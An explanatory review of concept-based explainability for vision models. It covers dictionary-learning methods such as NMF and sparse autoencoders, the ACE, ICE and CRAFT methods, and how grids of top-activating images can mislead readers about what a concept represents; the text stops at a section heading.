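# Ambiguity in Concept-Based Explanations of Vision Models, and the Formats Proposed to Reduce It

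## How concepts are extracted from a vision model and shown to people

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI that describes what an image model has learned in terms of visual patterns a person could recognise, such as a wheel, a striped texture or a stretch of sky. Researchers usually apply it to a trained model that was not designed to be readable. They look for patterns that recur in the model's internal numbers, treat each one as a concept, and show it to people through example images. Researchers developed the approach on modest-sized image classifiers, roughly between 2018 and 2023, and have since applied it to much larger general-purpose vision models.

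### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 standard classes include "zebra", "police van" and "chain saw". The network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before it. The list of numbers a layer produces for an image, or for one small region of it, is called the activation (or embedding) of that image or region. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later layers to object parts and whole objects.

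A convolutional network, the older design, ends in a coarse grid with one list of numbers per position. A vision transformer, the design behind most large vision models today, cuts the image into square patches and keeps one list per patch, plus an extra list (the CLS token) that collects information about the whole image. One version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels, turns a photograph into 261 lists of 768 numbers, or about 200,000 numbers in total.

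The last step of a classifier turns activations into one score per class, called the logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. In many networks, this step averages the activations over all positions into one list a, multiplies each number in a by a weight for the class, and adds up the results. The logit is then y = a·w + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. Much of the field relies on the fact that, because this step is a weighted sum, rewriting a as a sum of meaningful pieces also lets us rewrite the logit as a sum of meaningful pieces.

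Before concept-based methods, vision models' predictions were usually explained with a heatmap, which colours the pixels that most influenced the prediction. A heatmap shows where those pixels are, but not which visual feature the network detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method of the same name, gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, classifies as a shovel. The heatmap marks a region of the picture but doesn't explain the mistake. The paper's concept analysis identifies two patterns, one that looks like dirt and one that looks like ski trousers. People often wear ski trousers in photographs of snow shovelling, which suggests a possible reason for the mistake.

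### Concept vectors and the equation behind them

The word "concept" has no settled definition. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) by default defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, but notes that other researchers use the word for a meaningful region of an image or a feature that matters for the decision. Inside the network, researchers have identified concepts with single neurons, directions, clusters of activations or whole regions of activation space. Single neurons turned out to represent concepts poorly, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns, and because the network often spreads one pattern over many neurons.

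Most methods use a concept vector, which is a list of numbers the same length as an activation and represents a direction in activation space. The more of that direction an activation contains, the more strongly the concept is present. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, was the first popular way to get these vectors, and it needed a person to supply the concept. The person collects pictures of the concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues objected that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may not ask about the right ones, so they extracted concepts from the activations themselves.

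Several methods for doing so appeared within a few years, and they looked quite different from one another. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they all solve one problem, dictionary learning. In a common notation the problem is

A ≈ UV

The matrix A holds the activations, with one row for each image, crop or patch. The matrix V is the dictionary, and each of its k rows is a concept vector. The matrix U holds the concept coefficients: the entry in row i and column j says how strongly concept j is present in item i. Row by row, the formula approximates each activation as a weighted sum of shared vectors:

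aᵢ ≈ uᵢ₁v₁ + uᵢ₂v₂ + … + uᵢₖvₖ

For example, suppose each activation has only three numbers, and the dictionary contains v₁ = (2, 0, 1), which fires on wheels, and v₂ = (0, 1, 1), which fires on asphalt. If an image's activation is (4, 1, 3), it equals 2v₁ + 1v₂, so the image's coefficients are 2 for wheel and 1 for asphalt.

Concept extraction methods choose U and V to minimize the squared error ‖A − UV‖². Without a constraint, this problem has infinitely many solutions, because rotating the vectors and adjusting the coefficients to match leaves the error unchanged. Every method therefore adds a constraint, which largely determines what kind of thing a "concept" will be.

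| Method | Constraint on A ≈ UV | What a concept becomes |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The centre of a cluster; every item belongs to exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Concept vectors are perpendicular, and so are the columns of coefficients | A direction along which the data vary most; coefficients may be negative |
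| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | All entries of U and V are zero or positive | A part that can only add to the whole |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes U from A, and each row has only a few non-zero entries | One of a very large stock of directions, few of them active at a time |

Fel and colleagues compared the three older methods, PCA, NMF and k-means, on the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. PCA rebuilt the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But PCA used every concept for every image, while k-means set 95% of the coefficients to zero and NMF 44%. PCA was also the least stable when the extraction was repeated on different subsets of the images. Because PCA extracts what varies between images, it may miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of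 a dog. K-means assigns each image to a single concept, even if the image contains both a wheel and a road. Fel and colleagues chose NMF, the common choice at the time, as a compromise.

### ACE, ICE and CRAFT

Three methods dominated the field from 2019 to 2023. Researchers working on large models now treat them mostly as history and as baselines, but they are still the easiest examples for understanding how extraction works from start to finish.

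Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, explains one class at a time. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they took 50 images and segmented each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, object parts and textures. This gave up to 7,250 segments per class. They resized each segment to the input size of the classifier they used, a convolutional network called Inception-V3, and recorded the segment's activation at a late layer. They then grouped segments with nearby activations using k-means, discarded segments far from their cluster's centre, and treated each remaining cluster as a concept.

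The last step of ACE uses TCAV to score the importance of each cluster. A concept's TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations were shifted slightly in the direction of the concept. For police vans, the tyre and the police logo were important, but the asphalt under the van was not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of 50 training images of basketball, 48 contained a jersey, so the network had learned a real regularity in its data, though not the one a person would name first. In another test, segments of the top four concepts were scattered at random over a blank image. For 20 classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, which suggests that its predictions for those classes depend little on how the parts are arranged.

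ACE either assigns a segment to a cluster or discards it, and nobody can work back from the clusters to the prediction to see how much information was lost. For this reason, *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced the clustering with matrix factorization. Its framework, ICE, skips the segmentation. It takes the grid of activations that a convolutional network computes for each image just before the averaging step, stacks all positions of all images of a class into one tall matrix A, and applies non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). NMF suits these networks because their activations are usually zero or positive already. The result is A = UV + R, where R is the residual, the part that the concepts fail to capture.

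Since the remaining steps of the network are an average and a weighted sum, the logit splits exactly:

y = ū₁(v₁·w) + … + ūₖ(vₖ·w) + r̄·w + b

Here ūⱼ is the coefficient of concept j averaged over the positions of the image, and vⱼ·w is the weight of that concept for the class. In the small example above, if the class "police van" has the weights w = (1, −1, 0.5) and no constant, the wheel concept has the weight 2.5 and the asphalt concept −0.5. With coefficients of 2 and 1, they contribute 5 and −0.5, which gives 4.5, the same score as the activation (4, 1, 3) gives directly. The asphalt concept lowers the score because its weight is negative; NMF allows no negative coefficients. The weights are the same for every image, but only at this layer. At earlier layers, the remaining steps are not linear, so ICE has to estimate an average weight, which may fit a given image badly.

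The term r̄·w is the part of the prediction that no concept explains. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect by discarding the residual and having the network classify images from the concepts alone. With 30 or more concepts per class, accuracy fell by 2 to 5% for NMF and PCA. This loss is modest on average, but it means the explanation is wrong for some images.

Like ACE, CRAFT uses pieces of images, but its pieces take less computation to produce. Fel and colleagues start with all the images that the model assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, because they want to understand the model, not the people who labelled the data. Using only correctly classified images would hide the model's failures. They take random rectangular crops from these images, which avoids the filler that ACE needs around irregular segments and that can itself affect the activations. They average each crop's activations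 over its spatial positions and factorize the result with NMF. For a new image, they keep the dictionary V fixed and solve only for the non-negative coefficients that fit best.

CRAFT measures importance in a different way from ACE. Gradients, on which TCAV relies, are noisy, the more so the further the layer lies from the output. So CRAFT multiplies the concept coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, runs the rest of the network and watches how much the class score moves. The total Sobol index of concept j, a quantity from sensitivity analysis, is

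Sⱼ = E[Var(y | all multipliers except the j-th)] / Var(y)

CRAFT measures the importance of concept j with the total Sobol index, which is the share of the variance in the model's score that would remain if only concept j varied and every other concept were held fixed, averaged over the values the others might take. The index includes both the concept's own effect and its interactions with other concepts. When a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can also take the 10% of crops that contain it most strongly and factorize them again at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet combined those things. For "chain saw", the CRAFT paper interprets the resulting concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. These names come from people looking at the crops, because the factorization produces only vectors and coefficients. Studies with human participants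 supported the coherence of both ACE's and CRAFT's concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders on large vision models

NMF works well for one class and a few dozen concepts. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose activations may be negative and whose training data have no classes to analyze one at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers first used at scale on language models, avoid both problems. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, October 2026) calls them the standard tool for extracting concepts from large models.

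An SAE is a small network with two parts, which its users train on the stored activations of a larger model that they leave unchanged. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the two parts in the usual form:

z = σ(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder subtracts a typical activation b_pre from an activation a, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, adds a second constant and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. The output, z, contains the concept coefficients and forms one row of U. The decoder multiplies these coefficients by the concept vectors, which are the columns of W_dec, and adds b_pre back to give the reconstruction â. Training adjusts all the weights so that â is close to a and few entries of z are nonzero. The original method adds a penalty on the total size of the coefficients.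 TopK, a now common variant, keeps only the K largest coefficients.

The formula is still A ≈ UV, but the encoder computes coefficients for a new image in one pass, whereas NMF must solve a small optimization problem each time. The dictionary can also grow very large because training works on small batches. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with versions of NMF that accept negative activations, on DINOv2 and several other models, with hundreds of millions of patches per pass through the data. On DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts, a TopK SAE accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the activations, compared with 67.4% and 55.5% for the two NMF variants.

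The same comparison found that the TopK SAE was much less stable across training runs than the NMF variants. Fel and colleagues trained each method four times, changing only the random seed, then matched the resulting dictionaries as well as possible and measured the average similarity of the matched vectors, where 1 means identical. The NMF variants scored about 0.93 and the TopK SAE 0.54, which they interpret roughly as half the concepts surviving a rerun and half being new. Even carefully chosen example images are hard to interpret if the concept they illustrate would not have appeared with a different seed. Their remedy requires each concept vector to be a mixture of real activations, with small deviations allowed. It raised the stability score to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction.

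The largest worked example for a vision model, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses this stabilised version. Its dictionary of 32,000 concepts was trained on DINOv2's activations for about 1.4 million images, with eight active concepts allowed for each patch. Each patch's activation of 768 numbers is reduced to eight coefficients out of 32,000, which preserve more than 88% of the variance when used to reconstruct the activations. Some of the concepts are ones a person would not have thought to ask about. For example, "Elsewhere" concepts activate across the whole image except on the object in question, and the model uses them to classify images.

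Work from the autumn of 2026 accepts the SAE and debates its flaws. Mencattini and colleagues point out that standard training treats each patch independently, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the training objective, although a lawn or a staircase covers many adjacent patches. They find that one concept often splits across several dictionary entries, with holes in the middle of the object it should cover. Their version rewards agreement between neighbouring patches. On synthetic data, where the true concepts are known, it recovered them better in 288 of 300 settings. However, it reconstructs fine detail less well.

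Researchers also differ in what they train the SAE on. Some use one activation per image, typically the CLS token, and others use the activations of all patches, which ties a concept to places in the image. Chiaburu and colleagues used patches and tested whether the standard quality scores for SAEs, such as reconstruction, sparsity and overlap between concept vectors, agree on which dictionaries are interpretable. The scores correlated neither with one another nor with a test in which a language model predicts a concept's activity from a verbal description of it. A dictionary can therefore score well and still be hard to interpret. What a person can do with it depends a good deal on how its concepts are shown.

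### How a concept reaches the reader

People can't read a concept from a vector of 768 numbers, so every method has to translate the vector, usually into a set of images. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), which proposes a different format for comparing two models, describes the convention as an explanation grid of 9 to 25 images for each concept. The grid shows the images with the largest coefficients for that concept, a selection method called maximum sampling.

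To show a concept to people, one runs a collection of images through the model and the dictionary, sorts the images by their values in the concept's column of U, and displays the top ones in a grid. With methods that work on crops, such as CRAFT, the grid consists of crops. Methods that keep track of position can show whole images with the relevant region marked. ICE, for instance, rescales each image's map of coefficients to run from 0 to 1 and highlights everything above 0.5.

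When coefficients belong to patches, they have to be combined to rank whole images. Chiaburu and colleagues pick a concept's ten top images by the average over patches, but elsewhere in the same work they use the maximum over patches as the image's coefficient. The average favours images that the concept fills, while the maximum can rank an image first because of a single patch, so the same concept could yield two rather different grids. Instead of maximum sampling, Ghorbani and colleagues' published examples for ACE show three randomly selected members of each cluster, each next to the photograph it came from. Later methods mostly don't select examples at random, perhaps because coefficients provide a ranking that clusters lack.

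The default is still to show people the images or regions that most activate a concept. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, call this common practice for SAEs on vision models. They work with DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two of the current large models. The convention extends to models built to be interpretable from the start. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows the five test images that most activate each concept, from datasets of bird photographs, skin lesions and ImageNet pictures.

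A grid explains one concept. Explaining a prediction requires showing which concepts contributed to it and how much each one mattered, usually in a bar chart or a list with a number for each concept. The natural choice for this number is the coefficient times the weight. In the police van example, the bars would show 5 for wheels and −0.5 for asphalt. Averaged over many images, this product measures how much a concept matters for a class or a task in general. Fel and colleagues use it to find which of DINOv2's 32,000 concepts serve classification and which serve depth estimation. Grids and bar charts often appear together. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) shows the concepts behind a prediction in a bar plot, with four example images for a concept printed below it. For a photograph of a viaduct, the plot shows one concept that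 the authors interpret as buildings and another that they interpret as sky.

Bars that look alike can stand for different quantities. A bar that shows coefficient times weight is one part of the logit, and the parts add up to the whole logit, apart from the residual and the constant. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that the class score would rise for 90% of the images, but it doesn't measure by how much. Sobol indices are shares of variance, but an interaction between two concepts counts towards both, so the total can exceed 1. It is therefore correct to add the bars together only for the first measure. The choice of measure matters less at the second-to-last layer. Fel and colleagues proved that several common importance measures are all optimal there by the standard tests of faithfulness, because the network is linear from that layer on. They also warn against treating a concept's image grid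 as a reason for the model's decision. A "grass" concept may help to rebuild the activations for photographs of St Bernards without contributing to the classification.

### Three questions a reader can answer wrongly

A reader shown a grid of images has to work out which of their many shared properties the concept represents. Gu and colleagues show two SAE concepts that fire on nearly the same bird photographs and in nearly the same places, yet one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. Texture and colour are similarly hard to separate when they occur on the same feathers. To measure the difficulty, they gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the top images for a concept with the active regions marked, and asked which of two new photographs would activate the concept more. For DINOv3 on a bird dataset, it chose correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for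 guessing. The test is hard because it uses pairs that the vision model finds similar overall, and a language model is not a human reader, but a reader who understood the concept should still do much better. A cruder mistake is possible with DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts. If the top images all contain a rabbit, "rabbit" is the obvious name, even though the concept fires on everything in the picture except the rabbit.

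A second uncertainty is what else triggers the concept. Twenty-five images are only about one in 50,000 of the 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set, and they come from the top of the ranking. Kondapaneni and colleagues observe that the images with the largest activations tend to be the easiest to interpret, and call the resulting explanations incomplete. A reader who sees nine police logos cannot tell whether shop signs also activate the concept, somewhat less strongly.

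Readers also have to work out how the concepts combine. To interpret a weighted sum, they must take several grids, each with its own uncertain meaning, scale them by their coefficients and imagine the result. With eight active concepts per patch and 261 lists per image, the DINOv2 dictionary describes one photograph with up to 2,088 non-zero coefficients, so any chart a person can take in must omit or merge most of them. Short sums can also mislead. Someone who sees "dirt" and "ski trousers" side by side under the astronaut may conclude that the network needed both to answer "shovel". Whether it did depends partly on how close the next-best class came, which a chart with two bars for "shovel" alone does not show.

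## What a grid of top-scoring images leaves out

A reader can find a grid clear and still be wrong about which of the images' shared properties the concept tracks, or about which other images activate the concept less strongly.

### Images that are alike in too many ways

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) presents a grid of 16 close-up photographs of koalas as an example of a concept with a single focus. The concept comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Besides the species, the photographs share grey fur, a dark nose and a close viewpoint. The obvious name for the concept is "koala", but a concept for "grey fur seen from nearby" might well put the same 16 pictures at the top. A more uniform grid makes this ambiguity worse because its images have more properties in common. If the grid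 included a single grey cat, it would at least rule out the species as the concept.

If every snowmobile in the image collection stands on snow, no choice of examples from it can separate a concept for snowmobiles from a concept for vehicles on snow. A grid also has many possible interpretations. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) interprets grids of top images with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and its prompt lists texture, shape, colour, pattern, object part and object category as possible answers. Even this list would not separate the two bird concepts that Gu and colleagues found, one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density.

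Readers can name a concept correctly and still predict its responses poorly. In a small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, 16 people described two SAE concepts and then predicted how strongly each would respond to new images. Most of them correctly named the concepts "branches" and "water". However, their predictions correlated with the true responses at only 0.51 and 0.63 on average, where 1 would be perfect. Six of the 20 test images did not activate the concept, and only seven people recognised all or nearly all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. "Branches" was apparently right but too broad. Two concepts are weak evidence for a general claim, but this mistake is to be expected from readers who have seen only positive examples.

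### What lies below the top of the ranking

Kondapaneni and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a concept for roundness and a set of shapes that change gradually from a square into a circle. Suppose there are 100 shapes, and the concept's coefficient rises evenly from 0.01 for the squarest to 1.00 for the circle. Maximum sampling fills a nine-image grid with the shapes that score 0.92 to 1.00. These are all circles or nearly so, and a reader would reasonably name the concept "circle". But 41 of the 50 shapes that score above 0.5 are missing from the grid, and the nine visible shapes account for only 17% of the sum of all the coefficients.

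Maximum sampling uses only the order of the images, so a larger grid would not show whether a concept is for roundness or only for circles. Suppose a second concept's coefficients are the tenth powers of the roundness concept's. The circle still scores 1, but the shape halfway along drops from 0.5 to about 0.001, so the second concept is in practice a concept for circles. Both concepts rank the shapes in the same order, so their grids are identical at any size.

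Kondapaneni and colleagues also found the problem in a trained network. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and saved it after the first pass through the data, when it classified 94% of the digits correctly, and again after the fifth, when it reached 98%. They then used NMF to extract three concepts from each saved version. The grids for the two versions were practically the same. In both, for example, one concept had a grid of 5s.

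The difference appeared only in a plot of the coefficients of all the images. Both "5" concepts also responded, less strongly, to 3s and 8s, but in one version these responses were weaker relative to the response to 5s than in the other. This affects accuracy because a network that partly detects a 5 in a 3 is more likely to confuse the two. The digits that the earlier version classified with little certainty had small, noisy coefficients, so maximum sampling never picked them.

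Other extraction methods did not help. K-means also produced matching grids, since the images nearest to a cluster's centre are the ones both versions handle confidently. The grids from an SAE misleadingly made the weaker version look better at separating the digits, probably because of random variation in the concepts the SAE found.

This network is tiny, and Kondapaneni and colleagues built the case to motivate their own method, so it shows only that the failure can happen. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) give better evidence of how common it is. They switched off ResNet50's neurons one at a time and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each neuron, they sorted the images by activation and calculated how much of the total change came from the images at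 the top.

| Most activating images included | Share of the neuron's effect, average over all layers | Share in the last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The top 15 images account for almost nine times as much of the neuron's behavior as 15 average images, but understanding them perfectly would still explain only about a quarter of one percent of that behavior.

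Lower-scoring images can also show an unrelated concept. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dogs and similar animals. Oikarinen and Weng found the animals by dividing the neuron's activations into eight equal ranges and counting the classes in each. Methods that described the neuron from its top images missed the animals.

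An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), reports a similar pattern for the neurons it rated most interpretable. Its automatic labels fitted images from the top 0.1% quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% had little to do with the label. Colour labels fitted these wider ranges better than object labels did. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable because, in a collection with 1,000 equally common classes, each class makes up 0.1% of the images, so the top 1% must include several classes.

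Both papers studied neurons, which often respond at least a little to a large share of images. A concept in a sparse dictionary is exactly zero for many images, so its top images probably account for more of its effect than a neuron's do. How much more depends on the dictionary. In the large DINOv2 dictionary described earlier, eight of the 32,000 concepts are active in each patch. In the simplest SAEs that Chiaburu and colleagues trained, about half of all coefficients were non-zero.

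### Would cleaner concepts solve the problem?

The problem could lie in the dictionary rather than the grid. Neuron 136 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to more than one visual feature, whereas a monosemantic neuron or concept responds to only one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. Researchers hope that SAEs can separate those directions. If every concept then had one clear meaning, the lower-scoring images would just be weaker examples of the same thing, and leaving them out would do little harm.

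Pach and colleagues offer the best evidence that SAEs move vision models in this direction. They devised a monosemanticity score, MS, which measures whether the images that activate a concept look alike. For each concept they rescale the coefficients to run from 0 to 1. They then take the similarity of every pair of images according to a separate vision model, DINOv2, and average it, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the concept strongly:

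MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ and aₘ are the rescaled coefficients of two different images, sₙₘ is their similarity, and the sums run over all pairs. The koala concept scores about 0.9.

Pach and colleagues examined five points in CLIP, and at each one the best raw neuron scored 0.01. The best concept from a standard SAE with as many concepts as the layer has neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.73, and with 64 times as many concepts the best score was 1.00. These best scores don't show how a typical concept scores, and a perfect score could come from a concept that fires on a few near-duplicates. But Pach and colleagues also compared whole dictionaries at the last layer, using a variant called the Matryoshka SAE, which learns coarse concepts first and finer ones after them. About 90% of the concepts in the same-sized dictionary scored better than the raw neurons. Scores rose overall until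 the dictionary was four times as wide as the layer, and then fell. Allowing fewer active concepts per image also raised the scores but made the reconstruction less accurate. The SAE reconstructed 31% of the variance in the activations with one active concept and 75% with 50.

To check the score against human judgement, 71 people compared pairs of grids, each with the 16 top images for a neuron or concept, and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". There were 1,000 questions, and each went to three people. The majority picked the grid with the higher score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart and 93.5% when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart. So people can see the difference that the score measures, but they saw only the top 16 images, and those can look uniform even if the images further down don't.

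Chiaburu and colleagues reached a less favourable result with 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. They tested how well a written description of a concept predicts its coefficients. A captioning model describes each of the 16 squares in an image. A language model reads the captions and coefficients for five of the concept's top images and writes down what the active squares have in common. It then uses that description to predict the coefficients in ten new images, five from the top of the ranking and five random ones. The correlation between predicted and true coefficients, averaged over concepts, ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

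As a control, they shuffled the captions in one of the combinations, and the score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions do carry information about the concepts. The language model also tended to do well on the same survey images as the human participants (a correlation of 0.62), although with only 14 usable images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. They did not test raw neurons, so the results don't show whether the SAEs improved on them. They also note that captions lose visual detail, so a low score may be due to the captions rather than the concept. The lowest scores, 0.02 to 0.16, came from TopK SAEs that were not very sparse, with 20% of their 12,288 concepts active in each patch. An SAE that picks 100 concepts per patch, one after another, scored 0.28 to 0.43.

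Chiaburu and colleagues also report monosemanticity scores, none higher than 0.11, whereas Pach and colleagues report roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for similar dictionaries. Much of this gap may come from how the scores are normalised. Chiaburu and colleagues divide the weighted sum by the number of image pairs, which is also how Pach and colleagues print the formula. Under that rule, a concept that is active in 1% of images cannot score above 0.0001, however alike those images are. A score of 0.9 for a concept as rare as koalas is possible only if one divides by the total weight, as in the formula above. Dividing by the number of pairs lowers the scores of rare concepts, and the sparsest dictionaries that Chiaburu and colleagues trained do have the lowest scores for every model and dataset. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the concepts are mixed.

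Human ratings are more encouraging. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 concepts on CLIP's patches, after smoothing the activations so that similar image regions have similar values. Five crowdworkers rated each of about 1,000 concepts for consistency, using its top images with the active regions marked. They judged more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the raters gave at least the middle grade. The raters did not see concepts from any competing method, so these figures have no baseline.

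Most of these tests skip the middle of the ranking. Wittenmayer and colleagues showed only top images. Chiaburu and colleagues added random images, but few of those are likely to activate a rare concept moderately. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the vision-language model classifies a neuron as monosemantic or not from its top 20 images out of 50,000. A neuron whose top 20 images all show skiing could easily be classified as monosemantic even if it also responds moderately to dogs.

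Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested the whole range of activations, though for verbal descriptions of raw neurons. They took 100 neurons each from ResNet50 and a vision transformer, along with descriptions from five automatic methods. Crowdworkers marked which of 90 images contained the thing described, and the score was the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations. The average scores were low, from 0.12 to 0.19. Oikarinen and Weng's own method scored highest, and it was the only one that fits its description to the full range of activations. Two methods that use language models to write detailed descriptions scored only about 0.12, which Oikarinen and colleagues think is partly because descriptions based on top images are too specific to cover the weaker responses. They expect such methods to do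 better on SAE concepts, which they regard as more monosemantic, but they did not test any.

### Concepts that come in degrees

Kondapaneni and colleagues doubt that readers could interpret the grids reliably even with a perfect dictionary. In their view, roundness is too ambiguous to have a single clear meaning, but the shapes that activate it are too closely related to count as several meanings, so it is neither monosemantic nor polysemantic.

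Whether the roundness concept is monosemantic depends on the definition. If a monosemantic concept is one that responds to a single visual feature, roundness qualifies, since the degree of roundness is a single feature. But its nine top images would all be near-circles, so the reader would still name it "circle". A concept can therefore have a single meaning that readers can't identify from its top images, and most of the studies above measure something closer to whether readers can identify the meaning.

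A dictionary could avoid graded concepts by splitting them into narrower ones, but the boundaries would be arbitrary. If ten concepts each covered ten of the 100 shapes, a grid could show almost every shape that activates a given concept. However, shape 51 would be grouped with shape 60 and separated from shape 50, which is nearly identical to it. The boundaries could also mislead a reader who compares two models. If one dictionary has a concept for shapes 51 to 60 and the other has one for shapes 56 to 65, the two concepts overlap by half, and the reader might conclude that the models represent shapes differently when both encode roundness.

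Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, RDX, which looks for groups of images that only one of two models finds similar, would also have to cut roundness into such pieces. Others propose treating a family of related concepts as a curved surface in activation space instead of a set of separate directions. How common graded concepts are in real models matters more for the problem of display, and the roundness example doesn't show this. Neuron 140 of ResNet50 may be a natural case. Oikarinen and Weng call it mostly monosemantic because it responds to birds, but different kinds of birds activate it at different strengths.

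### Repairs that keep the grid

The simplest fix is to choose images from the whole range of coefficients, which shows the weaker responses that a top-scoring grid hides. For the roundness concept, one could divide the range into nine equal parts and show one shape from each. The grid would then run from a near-square to a near-circle, so readers would not mistake the concept for "circle". The coefficient should also be printed under each image, because without it a reader could not tell roundness from its tenth power. Including weaker images can also narrow down the shared property, if they have some of the candidate properties but not others.

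La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied the same idea to verbal explanations. They group a neuron's activations into ranges and find a separate logical formula, such as "cat OR dog", for each. In an automated comparison on ResNet50 by Oikarinen and colleagues, explanations with five ranges and up to 15 concepts reached a correlation of 0.15 with the neurons' activations, only slightly above the 0.14 for the older method, which explains only the highest activations. Both methods draw on a fixed list of concepts that lacks many of the animal species ImageNet models recognise, which may have lowered their scores. Oikarinen and Weng also find an explanation with 15 interacting concepts rather hard to understand.

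People may struggle to interpret a neuron's lower activation ranges however one presents the images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), whose work Oikarinen and Weng cite, found that people can often make sense of a neuron's very highest activations, but that this quickly becomes harder over a larger part of the range. A wider sample of images is therefore more representative but not always easier to understand. If the lower-scoring images seem unrelated, the reader at least learns that the name given to the neuron fits only the top-scoring ones.

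For rare concepts, the sample also has to be chosen by coefficient, because nearly all random images would score zero. Oikarinen and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in their crowd study. They favoured images that strongly activated the neuron and that an image-text model expected to match the description, then corrected the statistics for the uneven selection. This matched the accuracy of random sampling with about one thirtieth of the images. They aimed to score descriptions cheaply, so the result is weak evidence about which images would best help a reader learn.

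Near misses, which are images that resemble the top ones but don't activate the concept, address the first ambiguity. If a close-up of a grey cat scores zero, "grey fur seen from nearby" is no longer a plausible name for the koala concept. One could look for near misses among images whose overall representation in the model is similar to that of the top images but whose coefficient for the concept is near zero. Near misses suit concepts with a sharp boundary and are less useful for roundness, where the score falls gradually and the nearest shape with a zero score is a square.

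None of these studies tested whether adding near misses to a grid improves people's understanding, so the case for them is indirect. Oikarinen and colleagues criticise the usual way of rating a description against top images because it checks whether active images fit the description, but not whether images that fit the description are active. A grid of top images has the same gap. In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, most people missed at least some of the images that did not activate the concept, and showing them examples without the concept might have prevented this.

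Marking the active region is already common. It rules out properties found elsewhere in the image, and it would immediately expose DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts, because the marked region would cover everything except the rabbit. It works only if the concept responds in a compact and consistent place. Wittenmayer and colleagues measured how well the active regions matched object parts that people had outlined by hand, and their concepts matched better than those of two other methods, PatchSAE and SALF-CBM. Marking cannot separate properties that occupy the same spot, such as the colour and texture of a feather, and it gives no information about images outside the grid. It is also hard to estimate from these ratings how much marking helps readers, because Wittenmayer and colleagues' crowdworkers always saw the marks.

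## Why a weighted sum of concepts is hard to read

Better grids help with one concept at a time, but the reader of a weighted sum still has to put several concepts together.

### From coefficients to a class score

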